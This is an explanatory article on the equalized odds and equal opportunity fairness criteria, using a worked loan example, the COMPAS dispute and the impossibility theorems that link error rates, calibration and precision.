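# Equalized odds and equal opportunity in classification: what they require, how to enforce them, and what randomised adjustment costs

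## Classifiers, groups and the two kinds of error

Equalized odds and equal opportunity are fairness criteria for classifiers, which are rules that assign each person a yes or a no based on recorded facts about them. Both compare how often a classifier errs in different groups, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed both criteria and a method for adjusting a finished classifier until it meets them. The adjustment usually makes the classifier somewhat less accurate. People still disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

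A bank's loan decisions illustrate the terms. The target, Y, is 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. Nobody knows Y when the bank makes its decision. The classifier uses income, credit history and the bank's other records to produce a prediction, Ŷ, and the bank grants the loan if Ŷ = 1. The protected attribute, usually written A, is the applicant's membership in a group, defined by race or sex for instance, and the error rates are to match across these groups. This symbol is unrelated to the "group A" in the example below.

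Most classifiers work in two steps. A model gives each applicant a score, R, which is higher the likelier repayment looks, and the bank then approves everyone whose score exceeds some threshold. The best threshold depends on what each of the two possible mistakes costs. If the bank loses as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, it should lend to anyone more likely than not to repay. Lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn in interest, so they set a higher threshold. In the American credit scores from 2003 that Hardt and colleagues studied, the common cutoff for prime loans was 620, a score at which 82% of people did not default on any account. A lender that breaks even at that cutoff loses about four and a half times as much on a bad loan as it makes on a good one.

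### Two thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 500 would repay and 500 would default. The classifier approves 400 of those who would repay and 100 of those who would default.

| Group A | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Would default | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In group B, 400 would repay. The classifier approves 240 of them, and 180 of the 600 who would default.

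| Group B | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Would default | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

(The tables stipulate something no bank can read off its own books, namely what the refused applicants would have done with the money.)

A false positive is a loan to someone who defaults, and there are 100 in group A and 180 in group B. A false negative is a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and there are 100 in group A and 160 in group B. Raw counts are a poor basis for comparison because the groups contain different numbers of good payers, so researchers use rates. Every rate is a share of some set of people, and most confusion in this subject comes from losing track of which set.

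| Rate | Out of these people | The share who | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all applicants | would repay | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| True-positive rate | those who would repay | get a loan | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/400 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | those who would default | get a loan | 100/500 = 0.20 | 180/600 = 0.30 |
| Precision | those who get a loan | would repay | 400/500 = 0.80 | 240/420 = 0.57 |
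| Approval rate | all applicants | get a loan | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | all applicants | get the right decision | 80% | 66% |

Over both groups together the classifier decides 1,460 of 2,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of 73%.

In group A, the true-positive rate and precision are both 400 out of 500, or 0.80. They match by coincidence, since the true-positive rate is measured among the 500 people who would repay and precision among the 500 people with loans. In their textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write each rate as the probability of an event given a condition, and exchanging the event and the condition turns the true-positive rate into precision. The true-positive rate is the chance that an applicant who would repay gets a loan, while precision is the chance that the bank is repaid on a loan it has made.

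The false-positive rate is also easy to misread. In group B it is 0.30, which means that 30% of the group's defaulters got loans, not that 30% of its loans go bad. Of the 420 loans made to group B, 180 go bad, or 43%.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it counts both kinds of error together. A bank that refused everyone in group B without reading any applications would be right 60% of the time, only six percentage points below the classifier, but it would deny a loan to every creditworthy person in the group.

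Two analysts can correctly report different false-positive rates for the same decisions if they define "positive" differently. In this example it means repayment, the outcome that justifies a loan. Risk analysts often call default the positive class because default is what they are trying to detect, and Barocas and colleagues warn that this inverts the meaning of both errors. Under that convention, the 160 good payers refused in group B are false positives, and the group's false-positive rate is 160/400 = 0.40.

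### The ROC curve and calibration

Each group's error rates can be plotted as a point, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. Group A is at (0.2, 0.8) and group B is at (0.3, 0.6). A perfect classifier, which approves every good payer and no defaulters, would be at the top left corner, (0, 1). Refusing everyone gives (0, 0), approving everyone gives (1, 1), and approving applicants at random gives a point on the diagonal between them. For example, a bank that approved a random 30% of applicants would be at (0.3, 0.3). The classifier approves the same share of group B's defaulters as that lottery would, but twice the share of its good payers, so it does better than chance for group B. It does better still for group A, whose point is above and to the left of group B's.

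A yes/no classifier gives one point per group, while a score gives a curve, because each threshold produces its own pair of rates. As the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom, the point moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is a common summary of how well a score predicts. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good payer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, so random guessing gives an area of one half.

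Changing the threshold moves a group along its curve. Lowering it lets in more good payers and more defaulters, and raising it shuts out more of both. So no change of threshold can take group B from (0.3, 0.6) to (0.2, 0.8), which would need more good payers and fewer defaulters at once. The gap between the groups therefore comes at least partly from the bank's score, which separates good payers from defaulters less well in group B. Hardt and colleagues stress the same reading of the credit-score data, in which the curves differ by race. A lower curve means that the score predicts less well for that group, not that the group has a higher base rate of default.

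Scores can also be calibrated within groups, which means that in every group, a share r of the people with score r have Y = 1. For example, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 would repay in both group A and group B. Ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores without an explicit constraint, at least when group membership can be determined from the data. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict income from US census records, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes.

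A calibrated score with a single threshold can still produce different error rates in two groups. Suppose 500 people in group A have a score of 0.80 and the other 500 have 0.20, while in group B 420 people have 0.57 and 580 have 0.28. Up to rounding, each score equals the share of people with that score who repay, so the score is calibrated within both groups. Approving everyone above 0.5 produces the two tables above, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B.

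### Why leaving the attribute out settles little

An obvious first remedy is to hide the protected attribute from the model, which the literature calls "fairness through unawareness". This is the legal default for lenders in the United States. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the federal consumer-finance regulator, allows a credit-scoring system to use age as a variable but no other protected characteristic. Under the rule, neutral-looking criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic are unlawful only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. Two organisations are challenging the rule in federal court, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing them.

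But other features carry the same information. Hardt and colleagues call these "redundant encodings". Sometimes one feature is enough. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Such a feature can identify some members of a group even if its overall correlation with membership is small. Suppose a yes/no field is "no" for everyone outside the group and "yes" for a few people inside it. Each "yes" identifies a member with certainty, and a flexible model can act on it. More often the information is spread across many features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a slight statistical association with being female. One such fact reveals almost nothing about a person, but a browsing history contains hundreds, and together they predict gender well. If a model was using the attribute and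 someone deletes it, the retrained model will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining columns and be essentially the same classifier.

In *STRATA*, Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025) sort people into five racial and ethnic categories using only a person's name and thirteen public census figures about the neighbourhood. Their model matched self-reported race for 88.8% of 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina, and for 88.5% of a national set of small-business borrowers. About 65% of the voters in the underlying files were white, so a model that always answered "white" would be right about that often. The model also mistook 17.8% of the non-white voters for white, and Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor warn against using it to make decisions about individuals. Still, a lender's file holds much more information than the name and address this model needs.

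Deleting the proxies as well would discard many variables that are recorded for good reason. In Sharma's example, the length of a credit history helps to predict repayment but also indicates age. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) relays Barocas and Selbst's observation that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are justifiably relevant to the decision, so accuracy falls for everyone.

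A simpler objection is that hiding the attribute, even if it worked perfectly, would guarantee nothing about the model's errors. The example didn't specify whether the bank's model had access to group membership, and the 160 good payers in group B are refused either way. In the 2003 credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that, among people who would not default, a single threshold for everybody left Black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people.

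### Equal approval rates and the 2016 proposal

Demographic parity constrains the decisions rather than the inputs. It requires the share of people who get a yes to be the same in every group, whatever their true outcomes. In the example the shares are 0.50 and 0.42, so the classifier narrowly fails. A looser version requires the lower share divided by the higher to be at least 0.8, a figure borrowed from the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of discrimination law. Here the ratio is 0.84, so the bank passes, even though good payers are refused 40% of the time in group B and 20% in group A.

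The idea appeals to anyone who thinks all groups have an equal claim to the good being handed out. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, saw two defects in it.

First, approval rates can be equal even when one group is treated carelessly. The bank could reach parity by approving 80 more people in group B who would all default. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 0.50, but no more good payers would get loans, and precision in group B would drop from 0.57 to 0.48. Barocas and colleagues describe how this can reinforce itself. An employer who picks carefully from one group and carelessly from another will later find that the second group performed worse, and the poor record will look like evidence about the group.

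Second, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. In this example, it would approve 500 people in group A and 400 in group B. Any rule that satisfies demographic parity here must get at least 100 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, however good the bank's information becomes.

The 2016 proposal addressed both defects by comparing people who share the same true outcome, good payers with good payers and defaulters with defaulters. Equalized odds requires equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups, while equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates. The flawless classifier now satisfies both, with a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in each group. The 80 reckless loans would not help the bank meet either criterion, because they leave group B's true-positive rate at 0.60 and raise its false-positive rate from 0.30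 to 0.43, further from group A's 0.20. Researchers on educational testing had already worked out similar measures in the 1960s and 1970s. The proposal was practical for machine learning because it needs little information. An outsider who has never seen the bank's model can check either criterion from the eight inner counts of the two tables, provided that someone supplies the true outcomes.

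## The two criteria and how to choose between them

A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome:

Ŷ ⊥ A | Y

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". When Y and Ŷ can only be 0 or 1, the condition comes down to two equations, which must hold for any two groups a and b:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

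Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper equation makes the true-positive rates equal, and the lower one makes the false-positive rates equal. Equal opportunity is the upper equation alone, which requires independence only among people with Y = 1.

In the loan example, equalized odds requires the two groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and equal approval rates among applicants who would default. Equal opportunity requires equal rates only among those who would repay. The bank currently fails both criteria.

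Neither criterion requires the bank to approve equal shares of the two groups. If the error rates in group B matched those in group A, the bank would approve 320 good payers and 120 defaulters in group B, for a total of 440 people, compared with 500 in group A. Equalized odds permits this difference because it comes entirely from the base rates. Hardt and colleagues also define equalized odds for scores, as R ⊥ A | Y. This requirement is stronger because a score that meets it gives equal error rates at every threshold.

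A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. So does a bank that refuses everyone, because both rates are 0 in every group, and a bank that approves everyone, because both rates are 1. In the example, refusing everyone is right 55% of the time and approving everyone 45%, while the classifier that fails both criteria is right 73% of the time. Satisfying either criterion therefore doesn't show that a classifier predicts well. Hardt and colleagues treat the criteria as constraints and look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy them.

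### Which outcome counts as Y = 1

Equal opportunity protects the people with Y = 1, so its effect depends on which outcome is labelled 1. Suppose the bank adopts the risk analysts' convention and uses 1 for default in the outcome and for refusal in the prediction. The true-positive rate is then the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses, which is one minus the false-positive rate under the old labels. Equal opportunity under the new labels therefore requires equal false-positive rates under the old ones.

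With the labels swapped, the rates being compared are the shares of defaulters refused, which are 400/500 = 0.80 in group A and 420/600 = 0.70 in group B. The bank could satisfy "equal opportunity" by refusing 60 more of group B's defaulters, without lending to any of the 160 good payers it wrongly refuses there. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it constrains both rates, so swapping the labels only swaps its two equations.

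The choice is fairly easy for a loan, because approval is a benefit, repayment merits it, and the person wronged by an error is the good payer who is refused. In pretrial detention the roles are reversed. A tool would typically predict crime, with Y = 1 for someone who would offend if released and Ŷ = 1 for detention. Applied mechanically, equal opportunity would then require the court to detain the same share of future offenders in each group, but it would not limit how much the share of harmless people detained could differ between groups. Those harmless people have the most to lose from an error, and protecting them means equalising the false-positive rate. Likewise, the person to protect in a fraud inquiry is the honest claimant. A simple way to avoid confusion is to let Y = 1 stand for whatever earns the better treatment, such as repaying, not offending or filing an honest claim.

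Even with the right label, equal error rates can still cause unequal harm. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that a wrongful refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, and proposes weighting each error by an estimate of the damage. That would track what people actually lose, but it needs a credible estimate of how much a mistake harms each kind of person, while equal opportunity needs only counts of decisions and outcomes.

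### When errors among people with Y = 0 matter

Equal opportunity does not limit how differently the bank treats defaulters in the two groups. Suppose the bank has no better data and decides to raise group B's true-positive rate to 0.80 by approving, at random, half of the 580 people it had refused. It would approve 80 more good payers and 210 more defaulters. The bank would then satisfy equal opportunity, but the false-positive rate in group B would rise from 0.30 to 0.65, compared with 0.20 in group A.

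A default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this harm as a change in credit score. In their simulations, a borrower gained 75 points for repaying and lost 150 for defaulting. With those figures, a loan helps the borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The 290 extra loans in group B would lower the borrowers' scores by a total of 25,500 points, or an average of about 88 points each.

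The bank in the example lends to applicants with at least an even chance of repaying, but a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan needs an 80% chance. It therefore turns down some applicants whom loans would still help on average. A criterion that pushes such a lender to approve somewhat more people in a disadvantaged group can help them. Liu and colleagues proved that it can also raise approvals so much that the group's average credit score falls. This can happen under some score distributions when the group is a small enough share of applicants, because the lender may then find it cheaper to loosen the standard for that group than to tighten it for everyone else. They also found that equal opportunity can lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it only maximised profit. This happens when the profit-maximising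 lender would approve a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of the group's good payers.

Liu and colleagues ran their model on the 2003 credit scores of Black and white borrowers, assuming that a default cost the lender either four or ten times the profit on a repaid loan. Equal opportunity didn't lower either group's average score at either cost, but demographic parity lowered the average for Black borrowers at the fourfold cost. The equal opportunity result is reassuring about over-lending, though the model assumes that a refusal doesn't affect an applicant's score, and a credit score captures only part of what a default does to someone.

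The false-positive rate also matters because it affects how much people gain by becoming qualified. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (2018) models a labour market in which workers decide whether to acquire a skill and employers hire on an imperfect signal of it. A worker's reward for acquiring the skill depends on how much it raises the chance of being hired, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Equalized odds makes that difference the same in both groups, and in the model the groups then end up equally skilled, which equal opportunity does not guarantee. In the loan example, becoming a good payer raises the chance of a loan by 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The bank's random approvals satisfy equal opportunity but halve group B's figure to 0.15.

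Equalized odds would rule that policy out, but it holds every group to the accuracy of the group the score predicts worst. In the credit-score study, it cost the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity did. The case for equalized odds is strong where a false positive hurts the recipient or third parties, and weaker where it hurts only the decision maker.

### Who pays for poor predictions

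Hardt and colleagues also defend their criteria by the incentives they create. A company that only maximises profit may decide that predicting well for a small group isn't worth the effort. It then can't identify the group's qualified members, so it refuses many of them. Either criterion would force the company to make some less profitable decisions, and it could recover the lost profit by collecting better data on the group. This moves what they call the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected class to the decision maker, who can reduce it.

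Suppose the bank in the example could buy data that let it predict group B as well as group A, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. Its incentive to buy the data is the number of extra correct decisions it would make. The table shows this number, assuming that the bank always minimises errors within the constraint and has only its present yes/no predictions until it buys the data.

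| Constraint on the bank | Gain if group B has 1,000 applicants | Gain if group B has 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 14 |
| Equal opportunity | 215 | 27 |
| Equalized odds | 290 | 164 |

Without a constraint, better data on group B improves only the bank's decisions within that group, from 660 correct to 800. Under equalized odds, the best pair of rates the bank can reach in both groups is group B's, so it gets 650 of group A's cases right instead of the 800 it otherwise could. Better data on group B recovers those 150 decisions too, however few people group B contains. Hardt and colleagues make the same point when they call the incentive from equalized odds much stronger, because the loss from a small group is not proportional to its size. Equal opportunity gives a weaker incentive, which does shrink with the group.

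But while the bank waits for better data, creditworthy people in group A also bear part of the burden, even though they can't improve the bank's data any more than group B can. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to refuse 100 good payers in group A whom the bank used to approve. Equalized odds has the same effect on them, whatever the size of group B. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge a mild form of this in the credit data, where equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for good payers of every race.

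Other theoretical work supports the idea that a fairness constraint gives firms an incentive to improve their data. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that without a constraint, flawed data on one group doesn't change a firm's decisions about the other, so the firm has little reason to fix the data if the affected group is small. A fairness constraint links the two groups' thresholds, which makes fixing the data worth more. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a job portal that recommends candidates. With perfect information, a fair portal and an unconstrained one do equally well, but with poor information the fair one does worse, so it has more to gain from learning about candidates. Both results are about model firms, so they don't show whether an actual lender under such a rule would buy better data or just absorb the loss.

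It is also unclear whether a lender could get the data. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied credit reports for 50 million American consumers and found that a widely used credit score predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, by about 7% and 9% on a standard measure (the area under the ROC curve). Training a separate model for each group barely narrowed the gap. About half of it came from the contents of the files, such as few past loans or a short history. Better statistics can't fix that, because the missing records are of loans that were never made. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by up to half. Lending more to people with short credit files would presumably add to those files over time, but the lender that takes the early losses would share the benefit with its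 competitors.

*Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz, 2025) shows that competing lenders can each satisfy equal opportunity while the market as a whole does not. Suppose two lenders each approve 60% of good payers in both groups, so each would pass its own audit. If they judge group A on unrelated information, 84% of its good payers will get an offer from at least one lender. If both rely on the same thin credit file for group B, they refuse the same people, and only 60% of its good payers will get an offer.

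A regulator can also undermine the incentive by choosing a poor measure of the gap. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) criticises a measure that multiplies a group's disparity by the group's share of the data. A firm can improve its result on that measure by collecting less data about the people it predicts badly, the opposite of what Hardt and colleagues want. Equalized odds and equal opportunity compare the groups' rates without weighting them by group size, so a firm gains no such advantage.

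### Two causal stories with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues call both criteria oblivious, because whether a classifier meets them depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and the output, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. It doesn't depend on what information went into the model or why that information predicts the outcome. An outsider can therefore check a secret model, but can learn only a limited amount from the check. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this limit by constructing two situations that look very different morally but produce identical data.

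Both have two groups of equal size, labelled A = 1 and A = −1, and an outcome of Y = 1 for people who would repay and Y = −1 for people who would default. In the group with A = 1, 88% would repay, compared with 12% in the other group.

In the profiling case, the lender has a financial record X for each person, equal to Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The record is related to group membership only through repayment. But the groups' base rates differ so much that membership is also evidence about repayment, and a lender that wants the most accurate score will use it. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of repayment are 2X + 2A. The best score is therefore R = X + A, which adds one point for everyone in one group and subtracts one point for everyone in the other.

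In the wealth case, the lender knows each person's wealth, W, and repayment depends on nothing else. The log-odds of repayment are 2W in both groups, so the best score is R = W. The groups differ because the one with A = 1 is richer. Its wealth follows a mixture of two bell curves, with 88% of people in a curve centred on 2 and 12% in one centred on 0. In the other group, 88% are in a curve centred on −2 and 12% in one centred on 0.

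The joint distribution of Y, A and R is identical in the two cases because each group has the same distribution of scores in both, and the same probability of repayment at each score. In the profiling case, the score for the group with A = 1 is 1 + Y + noise. This is 2 plus noise for the 88% who would repay and 0 plus noise for the rest, which is exactly the distribution of wealth in the other case. The same calculation works for the group with A = −1. In both cases, people with score r have log-odds of 2r of repaying, whichever group they belong to.

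Suppose the lender approves everyone more likely than not to repay, which means everyone with a score above 0. For the two groups, an auditor would find true-positive rates of 0.98 and 0.50 and false-positive rates of 0.50 and 0.02. The score fails equalized odds badly, but the auditor can't tell from these figures whether the lender is penalizing people for their ancestry or judging them by their bank balances.

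The same repair also works in both cases: subtracting A from the score gives one that satisfies equalized odds. In the profiling case, this removes the group bonus and leaves the financial record alone, which is what most people would want. In the wealth case, the lender used no group adjustment, and the repair introduces one by taking a point from each member of the richer group and adding a point for each member of the poorer group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination", which is different from ceasing to profile. Some people would welcome it and others would object.

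The result applies to every oblivious test, including demographic parity. An auditor who checked only whether people with the same score repay equally often in both groups would pass the score in both cases, and so would clear the profiling lender. Seeing the model's inputs wouldn't let the auditor tell the cases apart either, because a dataset could contain all three columns, with W = X + A in every row, without showing which column causes which. The auditor would have to know what the columns mean and how their values were produced. In *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) analyse the criteria with causal diagrams of this kind and reach a harsher conclusion, that equalized odds is "ultimately misleading". That seems too strong if the criterion is used as a measurement. In both cases the gap between 0.98 and 0.50 is real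 and half the good payers in the poorer-scoring group go without a loan, though the figures can't show why.

Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying their criteria does not conclusively prove fairness, and that a violation is not meant to prove unfairness. They also assume a trustworthy record of Y, which many fields lack. They offer the criteria as a way to find and measure possible problems, which someone who knows the field then has to investigate. For the bank with true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60, that investigation would start with what its files contain on group B, and whether membership of the group itself counts against an applicant in the score.

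## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration and equal precision

If the bank gave both groups the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same false-positive rate (FPR), its loans to them would still go bad at different rates, because good payers make up a smaller share of group B. Let p be a group's base rate. The good payers whom the bank approves make up a share p × TPR of the group, and the defaulters it approves make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the share of good payers among everyone approved:

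precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, only p can differ, and the group with the lower p has lower precision. Suppose the bank randomly changes some of its decisions about group A until that group's rates match group B's, a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3.

| At the common point | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers approved | 0.6 × 500 = 300 | 0.6 × 400 = 240 |
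| Defaulters approved | 0.3 × 500 = 150 | 0.3 × 600 = 180 |
| Loans | 450 | 420 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.571 |

A third of the loans to group A would go bad, compared with 43% of the loans to group B. The gap in precision would be smaller than the current gap (0.80 versus 0.57), but only because the bank would be making worse decisions about group A.

The same equation is easier to read in terms of odds:

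precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

Before the bank decides anything, the odds that an applicant repays are 1 to 1 in group A and 2 to 3 in group B. At the common point, approval doubles the odds in both groups, so they stay unequal. When base rates differ, equal error rates allow equal precision in only two extreme cases. If the bank approves some good payers and no defaulters, as with a perfect classifier, precision is 1 in both groups. If it approves some defaulters and no good payers, precision is 0 in both.

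Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this by solving the equation for the false-positive rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

Chouldechova calls equal precision "predictive parity" and proves that a classifier with predictive parity cannot have both equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates when base rates differ. The paper's statement of the theorem omits the two extreme cases, though they follow from the equation.

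Equal opportunity does not conflict with equal precision in this way, because it lets the false-positive rates differ. With a TPR of 0.6 and a precision of 0.667 in both groups, the equation gives an FPR of 0.30 in group A and 0.20 in group B. To reach that point, the bank would need better data on group B and would have to be stricter with defaulters in that group, which has more of them.

### The COMPAS dispute

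The conflict became public through COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Here Y = 1 means reoffending, so a false positive is a defendant who is rated high-risk but does not reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years, counting scores above 4 as high risk. As Chouldechova reports the findings, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated Black defendants low risk only about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

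Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, since similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Another group of critics, Flores and colleagues, showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova analysed the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that the scores were roughly calibrated and precision was equal at every cutoff from 4 upwards, but the error rates differed across the whole range of cutoffs. A large gap in error rates remained even at a cutoff of 7, which some critics had argued was more suitable than 4.

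Both sets of figures could be right because they measure different things. ProPublica measured the share of defendants who did not reoffend that had been rated high-risk, while Northpointe measured the share of defendants rated high-risk that reoffended. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending were about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. By Chouldechova's equation, if a tool had equal precision for both groups and flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, it would flag Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

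The same pattern appears in a model other than COMPAS. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained an ordinary logistic regression on ProPublica's data. The average predicted risk was close to the actual reoffending rate for Black defendants (55% predicted, 54% actual) and everyone else (41% predicted, 40% actual). Yet among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 48% for Black defendants and 36% for others.

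The theorem makes some gap in error rates unavoidable for a tool with equal precision, but its size depends on how well the tool predicts. Suppose a tool flags 60% of reoffenders in both groups and has a precision of 0.6. With the Broward base rates, it also flags 42% of Black defendants who don't reoffend and 26% of white defendants who don't. At a precision of 0.9, those figures drop to 7% and 4%. The gap matters most where a rating determines a penalty. Chouldechova models a sentencing rule with one penalty for high-risk defendants and a lighter one for everybody else. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups is the gap in false-positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties differed by a year, the less precise tool would give Black defendants who don't reoffend sentences about two months longer, on average,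 than their white counterparts.

Arithmetic can't settle whether the bank or a court should care more about equal error rates or about equal precision.

### The same conflict in a calibrated score

A calibrated score such as the bank's can still have unequal precision across groups, because precision depends on a cutoff while calibration is a property of the whole score. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore needs its own proof, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan gave in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

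They set three conditions on a score. It must be calibrated within each group. People with Y = 1 must have the same average score in both groups ("balance for the positive class"). People with Y = 0 must also have the same average score in both groups ("balance for the negative class"). For a yes/no classifier, the two balance conditions amount to equalized odds. For other scores, they are weaker than the independence R ⊥ A | Y that Hardt and colleagues require, because they compare only averages. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, complain that authors use the name "equalized odds" for several such conditions and then misreport which theorem applies to which condition.

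The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information predicts everyone's outcome perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, a score that gives 1 to everyone with Y = 1 and 0 to everyone else meets them. With equal base rates, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets them too, but it can't help decide who gets a loan because it is the same for every applicant.

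The proof starts from a consequence of calibration. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 would repay, their scores add up to the number of good payers among them. The same is true at every score, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of good payers. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

For each group this is a straight line in x and y. In group A, where p = 0.5, the line is x = 1 − y. In group B, where p = 0.4, it is x = ⅔(1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the point (x, y) must lie on both lines. The lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every defaulter scores 0 and every good payer scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide and other values would be possible.

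The bank's score averages 0.68 for good payers and 0.32 for defaulters in group A, and 0.45 and 0.36 in group B. Each group's pair of averages lies on that group's line, as the equations require, and neither balance condition holds.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conflict remains even if the three conditions only have to hold approximately. A score can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's or a judge's estimates as well as a computer's.

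If a score is uncalibrated, so that 0.6 means a 65% chance of repayment in one group and a 55% chance in the other, a lender who knows this has a reason to treat applicants with the same score differently according to their group. The lender can avoid this by keeping a calibrated score and requiring equal error rates only of the decisions based on it. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, point to work by Reich and Vijaykumar that takes this approach. The decisions would still have unequal precision, as they do at the common point.

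### Approval rates and base-rate tracking

Equalized odds also conflicts with demographic parity. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves:

gap in approval rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

The base rates differ by 0.10 and TPR − FPR is 0.3 at the common point, so the approval rates differ by 0.03 (0.45 and 0.42). When base rates differ, the approval rates are equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means a good payer is no more likely than a defaulter to get a loan.

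McNamara draws a less familiar conclusion from this equation. For any classifier that is better than chance but imperfect, TPR − FPR is between 0 and 1, so equalized odds makes the gap in approval rates smaller than the gap in base rates. McNamara calls this "partially equalized outcomes". Some people support equalized odds but reject any attempt to equalise outcomes, on the grounds that a predictor should reflect the world as it is. These views are inconsistent when the predictor is imperfect. Under equalized odds, approval rates also get closer as decisions become less informative, so a narrow approval gap may be a sign of poor prediction.

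The equation is exact only when the error rates are equal. McNamara also gives a loose bound for when they are nearly equal. If each group's rates at the common point could differ by up to 5% from the overall rates of 0.6 and 0.3, the bound would allow an approval gap anywhere from 0.07 in group A's favour to 0.01 in group B's.

Calibration, by contrast, leaves the whole gap in place, since each group's average score equals its base rate. A weaker condition, called base-rate tracking, requires only that the gap between the groups' average scores equal the gap between their base rates. For example, a score that overstates everyone's chance of repaying by 0.1 tracks base rates but is not calibrated.

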